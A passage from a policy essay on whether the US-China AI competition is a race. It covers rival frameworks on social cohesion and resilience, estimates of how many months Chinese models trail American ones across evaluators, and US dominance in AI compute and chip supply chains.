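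There are other possibilities. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to offer China a settlement, and Anthropic wants time for defenders to repair software. Repairing software is the more convincing use of a short lead, partly because it requires nothing from China. It is also far less than domination. Gwern's question is hardest to answer for politicians who say only that America must win.

### A contest without a finish line

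In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He sees competition in several areas at once, including the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, the technology that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not guarantee a lead in the others. The United States could keep the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies sold cheaper, slightly worse technology to much of the world and built it into machines. Kahl calls this an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks the sale of H200 chips makes it more likely.

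He had already worked out a longer list with Jim Mitre in Foreign Affairs. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, summarise it as five races:

| Race | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, with AGI as the prize | Narrow lead, which chip controls help to protect | Best models only months behind |
| To put AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow procurement and no early access to new models | The state can direct civilian technology to military use |
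| To put AI into the economy | Strong in software, with a risk of mass unemployment | Leads in installing industrial robots, which could offset an ageing workforce |
| To supply the world's AI technology | Investors favour wealthy partner countries | Offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems |
| To the bottom on safety | Tempted to cut corners | Tempted to cut corners |

The last of these is really a danger that the other four create, and the paper argues that both countries should avoid it. In its view, the United States is weaker in the other races than in the race to innovate, and could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider contest.

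Both authors deny that the AI race has a finish line, but they still think it matters a great deal who is ahead. They recommend strict export controls and tighter security at American research labs, much as Anthropic does. Wang also wants the United States to come out ahead, but he prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race, and he wants the country to build more power plants and revive its manufacturing.

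Some definitions of victory would not end the contest even if a country achieved them. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks's test, that the United States wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology, but that share could fall the following year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite end state, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race". The only plausible end state they find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, the AI race has no finish line only if no country can get far enough ahead to dominate. Someone who thinks a country can will also think there is something to win, however many other races are going on.

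Defenders can also deny that the races are separate. A country with AI that could do the work of its best engineers might use it to design robots, reorganise factories and improve its weapons, and the first race would then do much to decide the next three. Wang heard a short version of this argument at a party in San Francisco, where someone said there was no longer any need to worry about the future of manufacturing, "because AI will solve it for us". Wang offers the remark as an example of how people in the city talk.

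Kahl's evidence comes from models that cannot do this. It shows that the areas are separate now, but by saying "automatically" he leaves open whether they will stay separate. A country would still have to build the factories, though, and China already has more industrial robots. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years. It concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. Chinese policymakers have mostly focused on efficient models, adoption and AI in physical machines.

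The importance of coming first may depend on the two countries' relationship as well as on the technology. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen takes up Wang's comparison with the atomic bomb. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, so that race mattered. It is much less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen concludes that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

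Although Bessent's warning in September treated the rivalry as a struggle for survival, the United States is not at war with China. It could use the atomic bomb in 1945 because it was already at war with Japan. To use a brief lead in AI the same way, a government would have to start a war or convince its rival that it was ready to.

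## The case that social cohesion decides long-run advantage

If neither the United States nor China can use a short lead in AI to defeat the other, both will have to live with the technology for decades. Some analysts expect the long-run advantage to go to the society that copes with it better, even if the other builds better models. They define coping differently. Michael Mazarr, a national security researcher at RAND, asks what makes a society energetic and inventive. Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether a society protects its members from economic upheaval. Brian Jackson, also at RAND, asks how well a country limits the damage when AI goes wrong.

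Only Shapiro writes mainly about social cohesion, a society's capacity to stay united and governable through disruption. Mazarr treats unity as one strength among several. Jackson advises countries to become very good at containing AI accidents, which a country could do even if its citizens still distrusted one another.

### What makes a society competitive

Mazarr's argument began as a study of great powers. In *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (2022), he describes 15 months of research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A RAND team read histories of the rise and fall of nations, wrote country case studies and reviewed hundreds of empirical studies to find what successful powers had in common. They settled on seven characteristics. In *A New Age of Nations* (January 2026), Mazarr considered how AI would affect each one. He discussed the results on a podcast that June (RAND,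 2026).

The table lists all seven. The AI effects it shows come mostly from Mazarr's examples and recommendations, but those in the last row illustrate how the framework might apply.

| Characteristic | Meaning | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A shared drive to achieve things and shape the world | Success with a new technology feeds national pride | People who expect AI to take their jobs stop striving |
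| Unified national identity | Citizens feel that they belong to one nation | AI and targeted laws reduce false information | Anger over lost jobs and lost control deepens existing divisions |
| Shared opportunity | People can use their talents whatever group they belong to | An AI assistant gives ordinary people expert help | AI replaces workers, and getting ahead seems impossible |
| An active state | A capable government that creates conditions for success without controlling everything | Officials who understand AI govern better | Voters decide that officials are not looking after them |
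| Effective institutions | Public and private bodies work well and people trust them | AI, combined with reform, cuts bureaucracy | Citizens feel even more powerless against large organisations |
| A learning and adapting society | People look for new ideas and change what they do | AI helps with research and with experiments in teaching | People let AI do their thinking |
| Competitive diversity and pluralism | Many kinds of people, and several centres of authority | States, schools and firms try out different uses | A few companies control the technology |

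As an example of rising ambition, Mazarr cites Chinese commentators who took DeepSeek's success as proof that their country's scientific hopes were coming true. But his main worry is cognitive offloading, the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine. TIME (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time for a task did worse if they used AI early on. They remembered less and tended to stick to the model's first framing of the problem. People who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

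That fits Mazarr's general conclusion that AI's effect on a society depends on whether it gives citizens more or less control over their lives. Someone who asks a model to explain the law may win a dispute with a local agency. But if the agency used AI to turn people away more efficiently, those people would feel helpless. Mazarr says that Americans are barely discussing such choices.

RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026), a newsletter about the January paper, recommends that governments build up their own AI expertise, teach AI skills widely, improve the information environment, cut bureaucracy and support uses of AI that widen opportunity. It favors experiments by schools, states, companies and charities rather than having Washington direct all this. It would start with education, where, in its view, nobody yet has a good final answer.

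The 2022 study found that the United States faces its greatest risks in ambition, unity, opportunity and learning, but did not compare it with China, so the seven characteristics do not show which country is ahead. Mazarr thinks that even a healthy society needs technology. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024) argues that a country's strengths also have to suit its era. In its account, successful powers lead in the era's main sources of wealth and technology and have a social contract that their citizens accept as legitimate. The paper leaves open whether the coming era will favour China's centrally planned system or more open ones.

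### Polanyi and the backlash against markets

Shapiro's *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter, applies Karl Polanyi's theory to AI. Polanyi set out the theory in *The Great Transformation*, his 1944 book about the collapse of the 19th-century market order.

Polanyi held that for most of history markets were "embedded" in society, meaning that people kept them within social and political institutions. In the 19th century, governments began to let prices and competition organise social life, and treated labour as a commodity like any other. But labour can't sit in a warehouse until someone buys it, as steel can, because it comes attached to a person who has to eat in the meantime.

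As markets spread, people therefore looked for protection from them. Polanyi called these two developments the "double movement". Protection could come from social insurance and labour law, or from a regime that promised to control the market by force. Shapiro's example is Germany in the early 1930s, where democratic governments chose austerity and falling prices to stay on the gold standard. This left the public to bear the Depression, and voters lost patience, which helped the Nazis take power.

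Shapiro expects AI to set off another reaction of this kind, because it affects jobs that used to offer security and status. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI and that roughly half of those could be harmed. Law firms and consultancies already use AI to review documents and draft contracts, work that once trained their junior staff. Even if total employment holds up, young people may lose the entry-level jobs that start a career. Shapiro therefore doubts that cash payments would be enough, and wants governments to create more valued work in care, education and local services.

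Shapiro then compares how the United States, Europe and China handle the problem. The United States builds the best models but does little to cushion their effects. Washington committed $52.7 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories and research under the CHIPS Act, and in December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Incomes are already very unequal, so Shapiro thinks AI could make the country richer and its politics angrier at the same time.

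The European Union spent €3.3 trillion on social protection in 2023, or 19.2 percent of its economic output, and it has the most developed AI law. But it has few leading AI companies. Europeans may be well protected against AI but earn too little from it to have much influence, or eventually to pay for that protection.

China's government decides where automation goes first. According to Shapiro, it has held back driverless cars partly because millions of people drive taxis and ride-hailing cars. It has pushed AI in factories and elder care, where the ageing country is short of workers. Shapiro considers this a more sophisticated policy than repression, though a vast surveillance system backs it. The policy's weakness is that nobody has consented to it. If growth slows and young people stay out of work, the discontent the state has suppressed could return.

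Shapiro's comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because he judges Europe by its whole social budget and America largely by its industrial subsidies, and he gives no matching figure for American social spending. He picks no winner, since he thinks none of the three is well prepared. An essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives China and Europe the long-term edge, because China's government puts stability first and Europe knows how to share wealth. The essay assumes that AI will become a commodity that every country has. If the best models stay in a few hands instead, Europe will have less wealth to share.

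Shapiro admits that the remedies of the 1950s may no longer work. Companies can move their AI profits abroad to avoid tax, and unions and job protection help people less if wages make up a shrinking share of the economy's income. He suggests income support that rises automatically when an industry sheds workers, public funds that own part of the AI industry, and slower deployment in sensitive fields such as health and justice. All of these would need governments that can still raise money and pass laws, which is difficult in a society that is already losing its cohesion.

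### Benefits left after the damage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, focuses on the harms that come with using AI and is less concerned with what holds a society together. The "pentathlon" is the five races that Kahl and Mitre described. Jackson also borrows Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use, and adds that AI accidents, criminal misuse and unrest over lost jobs will slow countries during the marathon. A country should therefore care about its net benefit, which is the gains from AI minus the damage.

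He expects accidents to be a normal part of life. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated systems with little slack, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. AI agents make this more likely because they act without waiting for a person. An agent that should order one part might order thousands, and the mistake could pass into a supplier's systems before anyone noticed.

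Jackson sets out four possible futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, and only the costs differ.

| Scenario | Accidents and disruption | Net result for the world | What better risk management offers a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small and local | Large benefit | A modest extra gain |
| 2 | Bigger or more frequent, with substantial unrest possible | Small benefit | A chance to overtake an earlier starter |
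| 3 | Frequent and large, spreading between firms and perhaps countries | Small loss | A chance to gain while others lose |
| 4 | Close to catastrophic, with widespread violence | Large loss | Possibly survival |

A hypothetical example shows how a late starter could come out ahead. Suppose AI brings each of two countries, A and B, benefits worth 100 a year. A starts in year 0 but loses 40 a year to accidents and unrest, so it nets 60. B starts in year 2 but is better prepared and loses only 25 a year, so it nets 75.

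| Years elapsed | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 225 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 |
| 15 | 900 | 975 |

B is 120 behind when it starts and gains 15 a year on A, so it draws level eight years later, in year 10.

B's costs in this example are more than a third lower than A's. Jackson's own illustration gives the runner-up a saving of only 5 percent, and the effect of that saving depends on how harmful AI turns out to be. If A's costs are 40 a year, a 5 percent saving lets B net 62, and B doesn't catch up until year 62. If A's costs are 95, A nets 5, the same saving lets B net 9.75, and B catches up shortly after year 4. A small advantage in managing risk is decisive only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. Jackson agrees that resilience matters most in the worse scenarios, but by this arithmetic it might hardly matter at all in the best one.

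The example also assumes that A gets nothing from its head start except two extra years of income. If A's net benefit grew by 5 every year because it kept improving its AI, while B's stayed at 75, B would never catch up. If an advantage in compute compounds, as Anthropic claims, the result would be similar. Jackson replies in part that the leader probably couldn't keep the technology to itself for long. The leader would also have enormous development costs to repay that a later adopter could avoid.

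For simplicity, Jackson leaves out who gains and who loses within a country, which is the main question for Shapiro. Country A might net 60 a year and still become ungovernable if a small group received the 100 and everyone else bore the 40.

Jackson thinks that Mazarr deals with resilience only implicitly, and that Ding explains how to spread AI through an economy but not how to compete amid the accidents that follow. He recommends that companies limit how fast their agents can act, that power grids be able to run without AI, and that emergency services rehearse for AI failures. He also counts help for displaced workers as part of national strategy, since unrest is one of the harms AI can cause. Most of these measures concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it, so a country could adopt them without slowing its research much.

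### How a divided society could lose ground

Dan Wang, writing in The Freedom Frequency in November 2026, calls China an "engineering state", which is good at building things fast, and the United States a "lawyerly society", which protects inventors and their wealth. He used to think China was better placed for the long run. It had plenty of electricity, more researchers and a government determined to put AI to work across the economy, and it lacked only computing capacity.

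Wang has since changed his mind. The gap in computing capacity has widened, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American ones. He also sees weaknesses in Chinese society. Consumption is weak, unemployment is high, and the heads of AI companies know that the state could turn on them as it turned on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020.

Wang is also concerned about the United States. American AI companies have frightened people with talk of mass unemployment and worse, and have not convinced them that data centres won't raise their electricity bills. After candidates who campaigned against data centres won in November's elections, he wrote that the companies would have to make themselves more appealing.

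Jackson's article only partly supports the cohesion view. He reports that the Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public, but he thinks China's position has weakened, mainly because of a chip shortage. Public enthusiasm cannot make up for that. But a country that has the chips also needs data centres to put them in, and residents who distrust AI companies can stop a data centre from being built. This is the most direct way for social conflict to affect the contest. Jackson also mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, apparently by someone who objected to data centres in the area.

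People can also decline to use AI once it exists. Mazarr says that some Californian universities have in effect tried to make students use it, and that some students refuse, often because of the electricity and water it consumes. If enough teachers, nurses and office workers did the same, a country could have the best models and still benefit less from AI than its rival. Jackson adds that if a government mishandled a serious AI accident, the public might turn against the whole technology.

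All of this is consistent with seeing AI as a race. A country that cannot build data centres or persuade people to use AI falls behind, so public consent is one of the things it needs to win. Shapiro's more distinctive claim is that a country could stay ahead in AI and still lose influence because its politics had become unstable.

Mazarr expects AI to make many more people feel that they have lost control, a feeling the Brexit campaign appealed to with its promise to "take back control", and he thinks this might start a political revolt. Shapiro thinks that governments facing such revolts become erratic abroad. A government whose citizens feel protected can sustain an industrial policy for decades and keep public support for expensive foreign commitments, as he believes Western governments did during the Cold War with the help of the welfare state. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford,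 describes an unlikely but very serious risk that AGI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break and productivity collapses.

Instability in one country helps its rival only if the rival is steadier. AI could destabilize American and Chinese politics at the same time, in which case neither would gain. Shapiro compares the two countries and finds serious weaknesses in both, which makes this outcome more plausible.

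### Measurement, causes and speed

It is hard to judge whether a society is cohesive before seeing whether it succeeds. Mazarr says of a learning and adapting society that "you kind of recognize it when you see it", which makes it easy to find the right qualities in whichever country won. He also warns in his 2022 study that any of the seven characteristics can do harm in excess, so an analyst can blame an ambitious nation's failure on either too little ambition or too much.

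Mazarr acknowledges part of this, claiming consistent patterns rather than precise effects and offering the study as the start of a debate. Some of the characteristics are partly measurable, through education levels, social mobility and rankings of free speech, for example. According to an annex to the 2024 paper, also from RAND, the project went on to define measurable indicators of success. But AI creates new gaps in measurement. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point out that there is no widely accepted way to track how far AI is removing collective decisions from human control, the loss Mazarr fears most. Jackson's net benefit is easier to define, but calculating it would still require putting a monetary value on harms such as riots.

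A sceptic can also say that cohesion is a result of success. A growing economy pays for pensions and gives people reasons to be proud of their country. Mazarr's story about DeepSeek fits this view, because the technical achievement came before the pride. He answers that cohesion and success each cause the other. A summary of his findings on the American Economic Association's website describes successful nations whose strengths reinforce one another and failing nations whose weaknesses compound.

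This is plausible, but it weakens the argument considerably. If success can start the cycle, a country might gain cohesion by winning the AI race and then use that cohesion to stay ahead. To show that cohesion has an effect of its own, Mazarr needs cases in which the social strengths clearly came before the technological success.

The objection that AI may advance too quickly for social cohesion to matter is harder to answer. Social reforms take decades, and the 2024 paper looks ahead to about 2050. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thought the United States could fall behind in a technology such as stealth and make up for it elsewhere, but could not do the same with superintelligence. On that view,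 a united society could still lose within a few years.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, reply that the geopolitical effects of AI may take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim. But when Mazarr was asked in June about reforms like those that followed the Industrial Revolution, he said, "We don't have that much time." Jackson mostly avoids the problem by setting aside futures in which the first country to build advanced AI gains a massive and durable advantage. He grants that these could happen, but argues that so much uncertainty is a reason to plan for less extreme futures too.

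Shapiro's remark that "speed without protection accelerates backlashes" could be developed into a better reply. If AI advances very fast, people will also lose jobs and status very fast, and the political reaction could come while the leading country is still building its lead. It would have to come early enough to slow the project down. Opposition to construction might be quick enough, because angry voters can stop a data centre within months. A welfare state that could prevent the anger would take far longer to build.

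## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The size of the leading country's lead partly determines whether a political backlash could slow it in time. In 2026 most evaluators found the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some others put the difference at about 3 percent, and others announced that China had caught up.

The capability lag is the time between one country's models reaching some level of ability and the other country's models reaching it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), describes two ways to calculate it. The first is to ask how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The second is to ask how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. The second method requires a forecast, so nearly all published figures use the first method.

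The lag is measured from when American models passed the level that Chinese models have reached today, so it would stay the same if an American company released a vastly better model tomorrow. People who expect a decisive lead expect such a jump, so a short lag is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

### Lags in months

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests.

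Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and measured the time since the leading American model was last no more than one point better. The lag ranged from four months to 14, which is how long Chinese developers took to pass OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023.

Those data end in December 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, with closed American ones. It found that the open models had been four months behind on average since January, and 8 points behind on the index. But Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, after allowing for statistical error. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A cruder estimate divides the 8-point gap by the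 frontier's annual gain, which Epoch has found to be about 14 points, and gives a lag of about seven months. Estimates from the same data therefore range from four to seven months, depending on the method.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a similar statistical method but runs the tests itself. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 800, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the problems that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

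In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released this open-weight model in June. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 that summer, but only on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours,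 GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

The institute warns readers not to infer anything about other abilities from the result. It also says the result does not show whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Gaps in percent

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent. That is the difference between their ratings, 1,503 and 1,464, which are based on users' votes between two models' answers.

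The ratings use the Elo system, which chess players also use. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the difference is d, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Here d is 39, so users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent gap has no meaning of its own, because subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would raise it to 8.4 percent without changing the predicted votes.

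The 56 percent doesn't measure the gap in ability either. Both models may answer an easy question well, leaving the user to vote on style. Abiri's Chatbot Arena figures likewise show that voters found it harder over time to choose between the two countries' models, but not how far the models' abilities converged.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to a record low of about 3 percent. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that figure, and had put the gap at 9 percent in May and about 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Inc. Russia. The October figure compares scores on a set of tests called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The percentage depends on whether one compares points scored or points missed. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's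 missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14 percent more.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it in the top three on its Intelligence Index, within three points of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

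On the day Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early tests might overstate how well the model did real work. Later results varied widely by task. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end code, the part of a website that users see, but did badly on the hardest mathematics. A week after launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

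| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end code, rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert-level mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Turning a known software flaw into the power to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

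If the front-end ratings follow the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. This margin is slightly bigger than the one Stanford found in favour of the American model.

The blogger scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind American models on the Artificial Analysis index. On a preliminary ECI score, it was about five months behind. Kimi K3 was good at agent tasks and short programming problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI score also included FrontierMath, where it was weak. In *On Kimi K3*, another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the model was at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

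By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all overtaken it with new models. However, the ranking does not measure how far ahead those models are.

The gap in scores apparently grew from three points in July to 18 by November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model.

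But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GLM-5.2 scored 53 on an older version of the index. On version 4.3, the same two models scored 51 and 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, so the gap grew from 10 points to 12 without either model changing. If the new tests widened the gap for other Chinese models by about as much, they account for only a small part of the increase in the American lead from three points to 18, and American companies really did pull ahead in the autumn. Nobody has published an estimate of the 18-point lead in months.

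### Why the measurements disagree

A model's score on a public test overstates its general ability if developers trained it for that test, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the test problems were not public.

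In CAISI's private PortBench test, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The scores were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix faults in well-known software, with GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81 percent.

Training for the public test would explain this pattern, and Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. But such training is probably not the whole explanation. Among American models, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87 to 81 on the public test and lost to it by 61 to 78 on the private one, so the tests must partly measure different skills.

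The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, a government body, may have a political agenda. It notes that in the spring CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. The suspicion is reasonable, but the British institute also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI's next report was more favourable to China.

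Most of these studies date models by their public release, so they don't count the time a company had a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are a personal estimate, but adding something to the American lead is surely right. Unreleased models matter to an official asking what each country could do in a crisis, but not to a company choosing which model to buy.

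Scores also depend on a model's effort setting and on how much evaluators do to improve its performance. Mowshowitz points out that Kimi K3's published scores all come from its maximum-effort setting, at which it typically produces far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. The British institute made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

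Statistical error is also large. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that interval covers nearly four months of progress. A reported drop in the lag from six months to four could easily be noise.

### Whether the lag has changed

Because the methods differ so much, the best evidence of change comes from repeated estimates by the same evaluator. The British institute found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Epoch's estimate for open-weight models rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

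Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. Mozilla compared the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On the ECI, however, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models never meet.

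Neither projection deserves much trust, because a new kind of model can break a trend. According to SemiAnalysis, the gap closed for the first time in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. But three months earlier OpenAI had released o1-preview, which spent longer reasoning before it answered. On tests suited to such models, the gap was open again.

Much the same seems to have happened in 2026. Chinese models came closest in July, and then American companies released stronger ones. Tom's Hardware attributes the Chinese companies' later trouble partly to more limited access to chips and new defences against distillation. It also cites Epoch for a general gap of six to seven months, but the Epoch study with that figure, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity. For general ability, 80,000 Hours gives a gap of six and a half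 months.

That is very close to Epoch's average since 2023. The lag has probably fluctuated around six or seven months, with no lasting trend. Qian is therefore right that claims of China catching up go beyond the evidence, and the sceptics are right that the United States has not pulled away despite having far more money and chips.

As proponents of a decisive lead argue, if progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

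No evaluator has enough access in both countries to settle how far Chinese models trail American ones. An evaluator would have to give the same private tests to both countries' best models, including unreleased ones, with equal computing budgets, and record when each model was first ready for use inside its company.

A cruder test of the gap is to wait and see when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview. In July, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, and forecast when Chinese models would reach that score. Moonshot's trend gave 23 December 2026, and the trend for the best Chinese models gave March 2027, with a plausible range extending to mid-June. If a Chinese company reaches that score by the end of December, the lag will have been less than nine months. A lag that extends past mid-June will be longer than the 14 months Chinese developers needed to pass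 GPT-4.

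## Whether an advantage in chips can be held

American models have stayed six or seven months ahead on average since 2023, even as the American lead in compute has grown. Compute is still the best candidate for a durable lead, because a rival can copy a training method from a published paper, but every chip has to be manufactured and paid for. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of March 2025, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips.

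Very few companies can supply what is needed to make advanced AI chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 (100²). American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one device, scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90 percent of it. The market for lithography machines that print the finest circuits scores 10,000 because one company makes them all. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. By comparison, the market for using frontier models scores about 1,150.

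This concentration lets Washington cut China off by controlling a few products, provided that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperate. China has a similar hold over some raw materials. It produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics. Akimitsu points out that the ores are common and that other countries could build refineries. Likewise, no natural shortage stops China from learning to make lithography machines, though that is much harder than learning to refine gallium.

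### How much compute each country has

The commonly quoted shares of computing power, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They cover only the systems that researchers could find, in a dataset of 500 from 2019 to 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

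In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This agrees with Dan Wang's older ratio of seven to one in The Freedom Frequency. China's share is 18 percent by number of chips, but its chips are weaker on average. As 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch can follow the shipments from there. It then adds the chips that China makes itself.

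The American share of new compute is also rising. It was 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

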